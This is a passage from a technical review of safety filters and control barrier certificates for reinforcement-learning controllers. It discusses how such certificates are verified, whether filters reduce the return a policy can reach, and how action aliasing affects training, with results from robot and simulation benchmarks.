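The cart-pole has a control input, a force of up to 10 newtons, but the safe set in this test limits only the cart's position. The verifier's conditions allow the certified set to reach the edge of the tested region in speed or pole angle. If it does, the pole could fall past 30 degrees, where the proof no longer applies.

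*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply a general-purpose verifier to this problem. The program, alpha-beta-CROWN, can bound almost any function built from standard operations, so engineers don't need to design a new verifier for each type of certificate. For a CBF, they give it a box that contains the whole safe set and ask it to prove that every state in the box meets at least one of two conditions:

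- h is below zero, so the state is outside the safe set.
- max over the corners of the action set of h' + αh is at least zero.

The program first looks for a counterexample by following the gradient towards states with a smaller margin. If it finds none, it tries to prove the condition with a single set of bounds over the whole box. If that fails, it splits the box into smaller ones and processes tens of thousands of them at a time on a graphics card. It can choose which axis to split by multiplying the box's width along each axis by the steepness of the linear bound in that direction and picking the largest product. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

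### Building the proof into the loss

The bounds that alpha-beta-CROWN calculates are differentiable, so training can adjust the network's weights to improve them. In this method, called certified training, the network learns to satisfy the worst-case bound over each box as well as the condition at sample points. Li and colleagues report that, for a drone moving in a vertical plane, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

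If the loss covers the entire state space, reaching zero proves the certificate correct. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea. At each training step, the method calculates guaranteed bounds on the network's output for all starting states and all unsafe states. It then encloses the border between safe and unsafe states in small sets and bounds the direction of motion over each one. The loss is zero only if these bounds prove every condition, so the method needs no separate verifier.

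Set-based training succeeded on all 13 test systems, from ten random starting networks each. The largest system had nine state variables and took an average of 1.1 seconds. A system with eight took 1.0 second. On that system, FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and checking with an SMT solver, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in only 80% of runs. FOSSIL was faster on some of the small systems, including one with an exponential term, where it took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19 seconds.

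These results are limited evidence that the method would work for high-dimensional robots. None of the systems has a control input, and the networks in the study's comparison of designs had at most about ten neurons per layer. The system with eight variables is linear, and a network with a single linear layer was enough for a similar system with four variables. Kranzlmüller and colleagues found that the required network size depends more on how complicated the motion is than on the number of variables. They also describe the computation for a training step as polynomial, but it is proportional to the number of small sets around the border, and a curved border in many dimensions may need a very large number of them.

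### The cost of each extra dimension

Splitting a box in half along every axis produces 4 smaller boxes with two state variables, 16 with four and 4,096 with 12. The Delft verifier started with boxes of radius 0.2 and could shrink them to 0.005, a factor of 40. In the worst case, each starting box becomes 1,600 small ones with two state variables and 2.56 million with four. Adaptive splitting helps because most of the state space is easy to verify. Vertovec and colleagues found that their verifier could leave large regions whole where the conditions held by a wide margin, and had to split finely only where h or the barrier condition was close to zero. But the region where h is close to zero surrounds the safe set, and it also gains a dimension with each new state variable.

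Kong and colleagues measured the growth on a family of systems that differ only in their number of variables. The systems are subject to random noise with no upper limit, so the certificate proves a minimum probability of safety instead of certain safety. It is a function V that is never negative, at most 1 in the starting states and at least β in the unsafe states, and that falls on average as the system moves. The probability that the system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state is then at least 1 − 1/β, or 95% when β = 20. As in set-based training, a loss of zero proves that the conditions on V hold everywhere.

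| State variables | Cells | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method ran out of memory with three variables, so reaching five is progress. But each extra variable multiplied the time by about 20 on average. Even if the factor were only 10 beyond five variables, a system with 12 would take more than 30,000 years. Faster hardware would shorten these times but not change the rate of growth. Training a neural network in place of a grid has therefore not removed the main obstacle to reachability analysis.

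### Statistical guarantees

If a system has too many variables to divide into boxes, engineers can accept a weaker claim, that the conditions hold in all but a small fraction of states. Kong and colleagues first train a network in the ordinary way. They then draw N random states and readjust only the weights of the last layer, so that the conditions hold at every one. The conditions are linear in those weights, so a standard linear program can find the best values. If

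N ≥ 2 (ln(1/δ) + d) / ε

where d is the number of weights being adjusted, then with confidence 1 − δ the conditions fail in at most a fraction ε of states, weighted by how likely the sampling is to pick them. For example, with 40 weights, ε = 0.0001 and δ equal to one in a billion, about 1.2 million samples are enough.

The number of state variables does not appear in the formula. With a million samples, Kong and colleagues certified a ten-variable system in 94 seconds, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.00013. When they did not readjust the weights, the network broke at least one condition at one or more sampled states in every test.

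A small fraction of the states can still span a wide region when there are many variables. Suppose all the violations lie in one cube that contains 0.013% of the states. With two variables, the cube is about 1% as wide as the whole space. With ten, it is about 41% as wide along every axis, because 0.41¹⁰ is about 0.00013.

ε describes randomly chosen states, so it is not a probability of failure. A robot follows a path and may return to the same few states on every trip. If the violations lie in a doorway that the robot has to use, it will meet them every time. A policy that saves time by driving close to obstacles will also visit states near the border of the safe set far more often than random sampling does. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the certified probability of success holds only if the conditions also hold in the untested remainder. A safety filter built on such a certificate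 has strong test evidence but lacks the guarantee that a verified certificate would provide.

### Formulas in place of networks

Some certificates can be proved without dividing the state space. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose a certificate as an ordinary formula, together with a policy if the system has a control input. SMT solvers try to prove each condition within 30 seconds. If they find a counterexample, the language model uses it to propose a new formula. If they can't decide, a second agent tries to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step.

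In one example, a system with two state variables has to avoid a disc-shaped region. Its equations contain a cosine, and its two control inputs must stay between −1 and 1. The language model proposed the certificate 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside a circle of radius 1. The solvers proved three of the four conditions but ran out of time on the requirement that the certificate increase everywhere on the circle. The agent proved this condition in Lean on its third attempt, showing that the certificate increases there at a rate of at least 0.3.

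The method proved certificates for 81 of 105 test problems, compared with about 63 when the language model had only one attempt and no feedback. For 22 of the 81, the solvers alone could not complete the proof. The computation an algebraic proof needs depends on how difficult the algebra is and doesn't automatically multiply with each new variable. The proof can also cover an unlimited range of states, which a finite set of boxes can't cover.

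Cao and colleagues prove safety for a fixed policy, whereas a filter needs a guarantee that some safe action exists. But the policy's action is an allowed one, so in this example the same proof shows that a safe action exists everywhere on the circle. A filter could therefore use the certificate with a different policy. The method requires a formula simple enough for a language model to find and for a solver or Lean to check. Such a formula is less likely for a robot among irregular obstacles, where the flexibility of a neural network is most useful.

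## Whether a filter lowers the performance that can be reached

A safety filter may stop a robot from doing its job well, even if its certificate is fully verified. The filter forbids some actions, and removing options cannot improve the best result a policy could achieve. Whether the result gets worse depends on which actions the filter forbids and on whether the policy learned its task with the filter running.

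### A lower reward in the Delft task

Wang and colleagues used PPO to train their point robot to cross a room, once with a neural barrier filter and once without. With the filter, no path hit an obstacle, and the average reward was higher very early in training because the robot avoided unsafe regions from the start. The filtered robot then improved more slowly and levelled off at a lower reward than the unfiltered one.

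The Delft team says the robot learned a worse policy because it could explore less, as the safe set was smaller than the largest possible one. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The team compared its safe set with a larger one only for the pendulum, and it didn't retrain the robot with a larger set.

A barrier filter also restricts the robot inside the safe set, by limiting how fast h may fall. The robot can brake at 1 unit per second squared, so from a speed of 1 it can stop within half a unit. If the certificate h were the distance to a wall minus the stopping distance, with the team's setting of α(h) = 0.5h, a robot heading for the wall at that speed would have to start slowing down 2.5 units away, in a room only 4 units wide.

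The speed limit may also matter. The Delft safe set excludes speeds above 1 along either axis, but the reward doesn't specifically penalize breaking that limit. Speed lowers the reward only slightly, as part of the distance to the goal state. If the unfiltered robot was free to go faster, it could have earned a higher reward by breaking the limit that the filter enforced.

### The theorem for least-restrictive filters

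Oh and colleagues prove that filtering need not lower the return below that of the best safe policy. Their theorem concerns a least-restrictive filter, which meets two conditions in every state of the largest control-invariant safe set:

- The executed action always keeps the system inside that set.
- If the proposed action is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged.

According to the theorem, the best policy under such a filter earns the same return as the best policy that never fails. Apart from some technical conditions, the proof assumes that:

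- A least-restrictive filter exists and stays the same over time.
- Every training episode starts inside the largest safe set.
- Rewards have upper and lower limits, and neither the reward formula nor the system changes over time.

The proof uses two properties of the filter. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best return under it is at least that of the best safe policy. It also turns every other policy into a safe one, so the best return can't be higher than that.

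The formal version uses the equation for the highest value that a policy can reach from each state. With φ(x,u) for the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes u, this is

V(x) = max over all u of [ r(x, φ(x,u)) + γ E V(next state) ]

As u ranges over all actions, φ(x,u) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The equation is therefore the same as

V(x) = max over safe u of [ r(x,u) + γ E V(next state) ]

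which gives the value of the best safe policy. Because γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal. The result also covers imperfect training. If a policy comes within ε of the best return under the filter, it is within ε of the best safe policy.

The proof doesn't depend on how the filter corrects unsafe actions. The best achievable return is the same whether the filter replaces an unsafe action with full braking, the nearest safe action or a random safe action, because a well-trained policy can propose the best safe action itself.

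The theorem doesn't guarantee a return as high as that of the best unfiltered policy. In the earlier example, route A returns 10 points on average but sometimes fails, while route B returns 8 and never fails. A least-restrictive filter limits the robot to 8 points, as would any other method that rules out failure.

The theorem also does not cover how quickly a policy learns. Oh and colleagues show that an algorithm proven to converge still converges under the filter if its usual conditions, such as trying every action often enough, still hold. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms often lack such a proof even without a filter.

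### Returns in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on the two car tasks described earlier, in which the car must reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a wall. They trained the filtered policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also rewards varied actions, and compared them with CPO and plain SAC.

The filter that simulated its fallback allowed no violations in five runs per task. The filter that relied on a learned value function allowed fewer violations than either unfiltered method, CPO or plain SAC. CPO had the most violations on the goal task, and plain SAC had the most on the circle task.

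On the goal task, both filtered policies earned about as much reward as plain SAC. CPO earned much less with the same amount of training but eventually caught up. On the circle task, the policy trained with the simulating filter earned clearly more than all the others, including CPO after much longer training. The policy with the value-based filter did about as well as plain SAC.

The theorem can't explain why a filtered policy earned more than an unfiltered one. Any safe policy would earn the same return without the filter, so plain SAC must have failed to find the best policy available to it. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter sped up learning on the circle, where the reward for speed leads an untrained car to drive into the wall. The filter kept the car away from the wall, so more of its experience was useful.

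A good policy for these tasks also has little need for the actions that the filter forbids, because the circle lies inside the wall and the car can often reach the goal without going near a pillar. That may be why the simulating filter did so well even though it rejects any action after which the fallback can't bring the car almost to a stop within 100 steps, and so isn't least-restrictive.

The violation counts don't cover the training that built the filters. Oh and colleagues first trained the fallback policy and value function for two million steps, then compared violations over 100,000 steps of training on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The extra steps are easy to run in a simulator, but on a real machine they could cause many failures.

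### When the task pulls towards danger

The Delft result and the theorem agree once we account for the size of the safe set. The same proof works for a filter with a smaller set if "permitted by the filter" replaces "safe" throughout. It then shows that the best return under such a filter is the best return of any policy that uses only permitted actions. The filter therefore doesn't lower the best return if the best safe policy never takes a forbidden action, but it can lower it a lot if that policy has to go near the edge of the largest safe set.

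For example, suppose a car that can accelerate and brake at 2 metres per second squared must drive 100 metres from a standstill and stop at a wall. The fastest safe trip takes 14.1 seconds. A filter that assumes the car can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared makes it slow down earlier, and the trip takes 15.3 seconds. If the filter keeps the car at least a metre from the wall, the car never completes the task.

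*FAITH* directly tests this effect. An object moves along a line, with an acceleration of at most 1 in either direction, and must stay within 1 unit of the centre. The reward is highest 2 units from the centre, so the best safe policy moves to the edge of the permitted range and stops there. The table gives the average return and the share of safe episodes among those that started in a state from which safety was possible.

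| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, from a formula | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO trained with an exact barrier | −219.40 | 100% |
| PPO trained with FAITH's learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| PPO trained with a simplified barrier, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO trained with a simplified barrier, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% |

Training with the exact barrier barely lowered the return, as the theorem predicts for a filter that permits the best safe behaviour. The simplified barrier assumes the controller can change the object's velocity instantly. With a cautious setting, it made the return about 10% worse. A loose setting let the object leave the permitted range in every episode, and the return rose because the reward is higher outside that range.

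Filtering also cost little performance for a humanoid robot that had to walk without entering protected areas. In simulation, an unfiltered policy earned 2,428 points but stayed out of those areas in only 80.4% of trials. FAITH earned 2,365 points, or 97% as much, and stayed out in 99.95%. A simplified barrier at its most cautious setting was equally safe but earned only 2,094 points. Part of the gap between FAITH and the simplified barrier may come from training, since FAITH's policy learned with its filter, while the barrier was applied to a policy that had learned without one.

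### Adding a filter to a finished policy

The theorem applies only if the policy is trained with the same filter it is deployed with. It doesn't apply when a company buys a finished policy and adds its own filter, even if that filter is least-restrictive.

Adding the filter only after training can lower the return a lot. When FAITH's policy trained without the filter and then ran with it, its return fell from −220.64 to −230.45 on the line task and from 19.2 to 9.0 on a version of the circle task. But according to Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, earlier studies found that training with a filter improved final performance only occasionally. The size of the loss probably depends on how often the policy proposes actions that the filter rejects.

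*Turning Safety into Competence* studies a harder case, in which an opponent can exploit a robot's hesitation. Two four-legged robots play a game where one tries to reach a line and the other tries to stop it. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. The paper extends the theorem of Oh and colleagues to such games. If both players use least-restrictive filters and neither can gain by changing its strategy, then neither could gain by switching to another safe strategy, even without the filters. The result doesn't cover opponents that might take unsafe actions.

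In simulation, the policy trained and run with a learned filter won 77.5% of its games. A policy that had learned safety only from episodes ending at violations won 68.1% without a filter and 46.0% when the same filter was added for the tournament. It played about 69% of its games without a violation in both cases, so the filter reduced performance here without improving safety. Most other policies did become safer with the filter, but their win rates generally fell too. According to the paper, these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, and the frequent corrections disrupted their play. In a symmetric version of the game, where both robots tried to score, adding the filter changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points.

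*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) offers a general limit on the loss:

return with filter ≥ return without filter − √2 γ ε √δ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action under the original policy, and δ is the largest KL divergence between the filtered policy and the original in any state. Like CPO's bound, this one divides by (1 − γ)², so it is usually too loose to be useful when γ is close to 1.

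Projection can also make δ infinite, which makes the bound vacuous. A policy that chooses from a continuous range has zero probability of landing exactly on the edge of the safe action set, but projection moves every unsafe proposal there.

### The nearest safe action and the best one

One reason for the loss is that projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, regardless of how well that action performs the task. Another safe action slightly further away may perform much better.

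To compare actions, reinforcement learning uses the action value Q(x,u), the return expected from taking action u in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose that in some state

Q = −[10(u₁ − 2)² + (u₂ − 2)²]

and an action is safe if u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2. For instance, u₁ could be the steering and u₂ the throttle of a car whose tyres can't take a lot of both. The policy proposes (2, 2), where Q is zero, but that action is unsafe.

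Projection reduces both numbers equally and returns (1, 1), which lowers Q from 0 to −11. But an error in u₁ lowers Q ten times as much as an equal error in u₂, so the filter should reduce u₂ ten times as much as u₁. The best safe action is about (1.82, 0.18), where Q = −3.64.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, point out this problem for Q-learning, a method that learns Q and then picks the action with the highest value. They propose choosing the safe action with the highest value, instead of finding the best action overall and then projecting it onto the safe set. They prove that this gives the best safe policy if the learned Q is exact for all safe actions.

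The learning algorithm must also account for the restriction. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow. Suppose action A leads to a state where the best action is worth 10 but is unsafe, and the best safe action is worth 4. Action B leads to a state where the best safe action is worth 6. If both actions earn the same immediate reward, ordinary Q-learning ranks A higher because it counts the 10, which the machine can never earn with the filter in place. Gros and colleagues therefore restrict the assumed next action to the safe ones as well.

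Oh and colleagues cite this work as one source of the belief that filtering limits performance, but the two results are compatible. If projection is part of the training environment, the policy can learn that proposing (2, 2) leads to −11 and proposing (1.82, 0.18) leads to −3.64. It can then propose the better action, which the filter doesn't need to correct. The choice of correction matters most when the policy can't adapt to the filter.

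Searching for the best safe action at every step can take too long, because a learned Q may have many separate peaks. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, keep the projection but change how it measures distance. Their filter minimises

(u − u_ref)ᵀ W (u − u_ref)

over the safe actions. Here u_ref is the proposed action, and W describes how sharply Q curves downwards around it in each direction. (Formally, W is minus the matrix of second derivatives of Q at u_ref.) The filter thus avoids changes that would cost a lot of reward. The set of safe actions stays the same, so the new distance doesn't weaken the safety guarantee.

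In the example, W has 20 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weighted distance is then 20(u₁ − 2)² + 2(u₂ − 2)², which is smallest at exactly the best safe action. Lin and Xu prove that this always happens when Q is quadratic in the action. For other functions, they show that the loss compared with the best safe action is at most

L D³ / (3μ³)

where L limits how fast the curvature changes, D is the largest weighted distance considered, and μ² is the smallest curvature. If L is zero, Q is quadratic and the loss disappears. With the curvatures and distances of the example, the weighted projection is certain to beat the ordinary one as long as L is below about 0.6.

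The proof assumes that the proposed action is at a smooth maximum of Q. This may not hold when the policy outputs full throttle, because Q could still be rising at the limit of the action range. Lin and Xu also learn Q by assuming that the best next action will be taken, whether or not it is safe, which Gros and colleagues warned against. Their filter therefore finds the best correction for a single step, but it can be wrong about situations that will need several corrections in a row.

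Lin and Xu tested the filter on a simulated drone that followed a path around obstacles. The drone avoided the obstacles with both ordinary and weighted projection, but with weighted projection it stayed closer to the path near the obstacles and lost less value. The two projections took about the same time to compute.

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* addresses repeated corrections more directly. Its filter may change an action that is already safe if, according to its learned estimate, a larger correction now will avoid more correction later. This keeps the machine closer to the policy's proposals over the whole run, which improves the return only if those proposals are good for the task, because the filter measures the size of the corrections and not the reward.

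## How a filter changes what the policy learns

According to the theorem by Oh and colleagues, a least-restrictive filter does not rule out the best safe policy, but the learning algorithm still has to find it. The filter makes this harder because the machine often executes a different action from the one the policy proposed. Researchers disagree about which action the algorithm should learn from. Some treat the filter as part of the environment and train on the proposed action, while others treat it as the last layer of the policy and train on the executed action.

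### Two places for the filter

As before, φ(x,u) is the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes u. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns Q(x,u), the expected return after proposing u. The critic has to learn the filter's effect from the data alone. The algorithm doesn't change, and the filter can be any program that returns a safe action.

If the filter is a layer of the policy, the critic learns the value of executed actions only. To improve the policy, the algorithm backpropagates through the filter to calculate how changing the proposed action would change the executed action, so the filter must be differentiable.

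For a deterministic policy, which always proposes the same action in a given state, the updates follow these gradients:

filter as environment: ∂u/∂θ · ∂Q/∂u

filter as policy layer: ∂u/∂θ · ∂φ/∂u · ∂Q/∂φ

θ denotes the weights of the policy network. The factor ∂φ/∂u, which appears only in the policy-layer version, is the derivative of the filter.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that both designs have the same highest achievable return from every state. In each, the policy maps the state to a proposal, the filter maps the proposal to an executed action, and the system responds with a new state and a reward. A policy with given weights therefore visits the same states and earns the same rewards in both designs. The proof assumes that the safe action set is convex, so that each unsafe proposal has exactly one nearest safe action. However, training rarely finds the optimal policy when states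 and actions are continuous, so how each design learns still matters.

### Action aliasing

Suppose an action is a single number and is safe only if it is at most 0.5. Projection turns proposals of 0.8 and 2 into the same action, 0.5. Both proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so the learner cannot distinguish them. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

For proposals above 0.5, the policy's gradient is zero whether the filter is part of the environment or a layer of the policy. If the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic gives all these proposals the same value, so its slope there is zero. If the filter is a policy layer, the critic may have a slope at 0.5, but the filter's derivative is zero because lowering the proposal from 2 to 1.9 doesn't change the executed action.

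This does no harm if 0.5 is the best action. But if the best action is 0.2, a policy that proposes 2 has to lower its proposal by more than 1.5 before the machine acts differently.

A penalty of (u − 0.5)² on unsafe proposals restores the signal. Its gradient is 2(u − 0.5), which is 0.6 at a proposal of 0.8 and 3 at a proposal of 2. The penalty therefore pushes both proposals towards the safe range, and pushes the farther one harder.

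When an action has several components, projection cancels only changes in the direction of the correction. For instance, when a filter limits a robot's speed towards a wall, proposing a higher speed towards the wall changes nothing, but proposing a higher speed along it still has an effect. The filter's derivative is then a matrix, called the Jacobian, with a 1 for motion along the wall and a 0 for motion towards it. This matrix is rank-deficient, meaning that changes to the proposed action in at least one direction have no effect on the filtered action. In a corner between two walls, this can be true of both directions.

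When a filter switches to a fallback policy, the executed action no longer depends on the proposed one, so the gradient through the filter is zero in every action direction. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) criticises such filters for blocking the gradient and for adding sudden jumps that make value estimates less reliable. It proposes moving gradually to safe behaviour and reducing random exploration as the safety margin shrinks.

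Markgraf and colleagues argue that aliasing harms the policy-layer design more. A learned critic is never perfect, and its errors may leave a slope where a perfect critic would be flat. But the filter's Jacobian always loses the direction of the correction, however accurate the critic is.

A flat critic can still stop the policy from learning altogether. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats the filter as part of the environment, reports this for a cart that balances a pole. If the filter maps much of the action range to the same action early in training (aliasing), the critic learns that the choice of action makes no difference. The policy then has no gradient to follow and stops improving. A penalty that grows with the distance from the safe action set restores the gradient.

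### When the two designs are identical

A policy that picks actions at random can sometimes propose actions inside the safe set even when its mean action lies outside. For example, if the border is at 0.5 and proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.3, about 16% of them fall below 0.5, inside the safe set, and the learner can compare their results with those of the rest. If the mean is 2 with the same standard deviation, fewer than one proposal in a million falls below 0.5.

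For one class of algorithms with random policies, Markgraf and colleagues proved that the two designs make identical updates at every step if they start from the same weights. The critic in these algorithms estimates the value of a state and never receives an action as input, so it doesn't matter whether the algorithm records the proposal or the executed action. The algorithm then uses the rewards that followed an action to work out whether it was better than expected, using a method called generalised advantage estimation. Both designs then adjust the probability of the proposal.

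The result covers advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simple algorithm of this type. PPO usually has the same kind of critic, but the proof doesn't include PPO's extra limits on each update.

### Remedies for each design

If the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract w‖u − φ(x,u)‖² from the reward, where the designer chooses the weight w. The critic then predicts future penalties as well as the present one, so the policy can learn to avoid situations that need many corrections. In theory, the penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return, since a policy that proposes the best safe action itself incurs no penalty.

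A penalty in the reward doesn't repair the policy-layer design, because the filter's Jacobian still removes part of the gradient. Markgraf and colleagues compare two alternatives:

- **A per-sample loss** adds the squared correction directly to the quantity that the policy's training minimises. It moves unsafe proposals to the border of the safe action set but not into its interior, and it takes no account of later corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a similar term to PPO. Smaller corrections also make that paper's filter more accurate, because it relies on a linear approximation around the proposal.
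- **A penalty critic**, which Markgraf and colleagues introduce, is a second critic that takes the proposal as its input and predicts all future penalties. Its gradient reaches the policy without passing through the filter, so it can move proposals into the interior.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains the policy without gradients through the filter or the critic. It warns that aliasing can make a critic overvalue unsafe proposals, because the results it sees come from the filter's corrected actions. The policy learns to imitate the executed actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected and those the filter had corrected. In the number-line example, when the policy proposes 2 and the filter changes it to 0.5, the policy is trained to imitate 0.5.

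### Tests on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, getting a drone that moves in a vertical plane to hover, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and controlling a battery and a heat pump to heat a building cheaply. They trained each version seven times with A2C and seven times with TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy and a critic that takes actions as input.

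The table gives the average returns with TD3, where values closer to zero are better. Each remedy's return is the one obtained with the best of four penalty weights. The last column compares the computing time of the plain policy-layer design with that of the plain environment design, over the same number of training steps.

| Task | Environment | Environment with penalty | Policy layer | Policy layer with its better remedy | Relative time of policy layer |
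|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | 3.6 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

Without a remedy, the policy layer did much worse on every task except the pendulum, and several of its training runs failed to converge. This fits the prediction that a rank-deficient Jacobian does more harm than a flat critic. With a remedy, the policy layer matched or beat the environment design on all four tasks, according to the study's statistical tests. The comparison slightly favours the policy layer, though, because it had two available remedies and the environment design had one.

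The per-sample loss did better on the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles and the best safe action usually lies on the border. The penalty critic did better on the other three tasks, where the best action is more often in the interior.

The penalty weight also matters. On the drone task with the environment design, a penalty weight of 2 cut the filter's interventions from about 194 to 46 per episode and raised the return. On the pendulum task, the same weight lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5, although the filter hardly intervened even without a penalty.

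Without a remedy, A2C gave the same results in both designs, as the proof requires. Its random actions didn't always overcome aliasing. On the pendulum, its average return was −177 without a penalty and −25 with the best penalty weight. On the navigation task, plain A2C had a return of −19.5, better than any version of TD3, and every remedy lowered it. Penalizing corrections with a weight of 2 reduced the return to −56 and increased the filter's interventions from 57 to 100 per episode.

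Depending on the task and the remedy, the policy layer took between 3.6 and 12.5 times as long to train. Most of the extra time went into differentiating the projection, which was a general optimisation problem in these tests. The navigation task had the smallest increase because its filter only had to check whether one action was inside a set, while the other filters had to check that every state the system could reach next was safe.

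### What to record after a correction

An earlier benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues compared options for what the algorithm records when the filter changes an action. Suppose the policy proposes 2, the filter replaces it with 0.5, the reward is 0.5, and the penalty is the squared correction, (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25.

| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 2 | 0.5 |
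| Proposal with penalty | 2 | −1.75 |
| Executed action | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 and 0.5 | −1.75 and 0.5 |

On the hovering drone, recording the proposal with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, averaged over five algorithms. This held whether the filter used projection or substituted a random safe action. The filtered policies trained this way also earned more reward than the average unfiltered policy.

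Recording the executed action helped when the filter used projection but lowered performance when it used replacement. Recording the executed action can also cause problems for algorithms such as PPO, which assume that every recorded action came from the current policy.

Aliasing may help explain why projection earned less than random replacement when there was no penalty. Suppose the safe actions run from −1 to 0.5 and the reward equals the executed action. With projection, a proposal of 2 earns 0.5, the most that any safe action can earn, so the policy can't increase its reward by proposing a safe action instead. Random replacement still gives all unsafe proposals the same expected reward, but that reward is −0.25, so the policy earns more by proposing 0.5.

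### Training through a learned filter

*FAITH* treats the filter as part of the environment and uses no penalty for corrections. PPO trains the policy on the task reward alone, and the filter stays fixed during each policy update. The filter is a neural network that takes the state and the proposal and returns the executed action in a single pass. Its training minimises

‖a − u‖² + λ max(0, Q_h(x,a) + δ)

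where a is the executed action, Q_h is a learned estimate of the worst future violation, δ is a safety margin and λ is a penalty weight that rises during training. The filter doesn't have to search for a safe action at every step. When *FAITH* replaced the network with a search over 1,025 random actions, the controller was 18 times slower and, on the circle task, less safe.

PPO policies trained from scratch with the finished filter had average returns of −221.1 on the line task and 18.5 on the circle task, almost as good as those of the policies that had trained alongside the filter.

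A filter of this type enforces safety through a penalty, which a policy may learn to exploit. On the number line, suppose the filter minimises (a − u)² + λ max(0, a − 0.5), where u is the proposed action and a is the filtered one. If λ is 10, proposed actions of 0.8 and 2 both become 0.5. If λ is 2, 0.8 still becomes 0.5, but 2 becomes 1, which is unsafe. If higher actions earn more reward, the policy can learn to propose extreme actions so that the filtered action stays above 0.5.

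This may explain what happened on the line task, where the reward is highest outside the safe range. When *FAITH* cut the maximum λ to a quarter of its original value, only 0.01% of the episodes that could have been safe were safe, and the return rose to −208.2. At half the original value, 99.99% were safe. A projection with hard constraints doesn't have this weakness, because it keeps the executed action within the border whatever the policy proposes.

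### Training on executed actions

The policy-layer design takes much less computation if the filter has a simple formula. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) uses such a filter to train a four-legged robot to cross a field of obstacles. The filter predicts what would happen if the robot began to stop now. It checks 120 laser distance readings at 20 moments over the next four seconds, which gives 2,400 conditions, and merges them with a few others into one smooth barrier function.

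With only one barrier, the correction has a closed formula like the one given earlier, and so does the Jacobian. When the filter intervenes, the Jacobian is

I − nnᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and n is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the correction. The filter needed about 2.5 milliseconds for 100 states at once, compared with 2.5 seconds for an optimisation program that handled all the conditions separately.

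The training algorithm is SAC. Its critics learn only from executed actions, and the policy's gradient passes through the filter's exact Jacobian. The robot reached a 90% success rate after about 4.1 million steps, 31% fewer than with unfiltered SAC. Training with filters that checked only the present state took slightly more steps than training with no filter. A version with the same look-ahead but an ordinary solver learned about as fast as SAFTER, so the look-ahead probably explains the faster learning.

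On the training maps, the finished policy failed in 0.3% of trials with the filter and 4.9% without it. The policy had therefore learned to avoid most corrections, but it still needed the filter to prevent some failures.

Cinun and Hu also trained a version that replaced the Jacobian with the identity matrix, as if the filter passed through every change in the proposal. Success on the hardest set of unfamiliar maps fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. The number line example suggests why. If the critic has learned that higher actions are better, the exact Jacobian gives a gradient of zero at a proposal of 2, so the proposal stays there. The identity matrix leaves the critic's slope unchanged, so the proposal moves to 3, then 4, and keeps moving further from the safe range.

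The reward in SAFTER also includes a small penalty for corrections. Removing it raised success from 61.4% to 76.2% on the same hard maps but lowered it from 98.8% to 95.6% on the easiest unfamiliar maps. The critic may be part of the reason the penalty hurt performance on the hard maps. When the filter changes proposals of 0.8 and 2 to 0.5, the penalties are 0.09 and 2.25, but the critic receives only the executed action, 0.5, in both cases. It therefore learns an average of the penalties and can undervalue 0.5 even when the policy proposes that action directly. Cinun and Hu acknowledge that their critic cannot fully separate such cases. A penalty critic that takes the proposal as its input would avoid this confusion.

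### Optimising the policy and the filter together

Engineers who have a good model of the system don't need a critic. Chen and colleagues tune the controller and the filter together by simulating the filtered system from 512 random starting states, measuring how close each run stays to the goal, and differentiating that measure through every step of the simulation, including the filter. Every update keeps the unfiltered controller stable, so they can stop training at any time.

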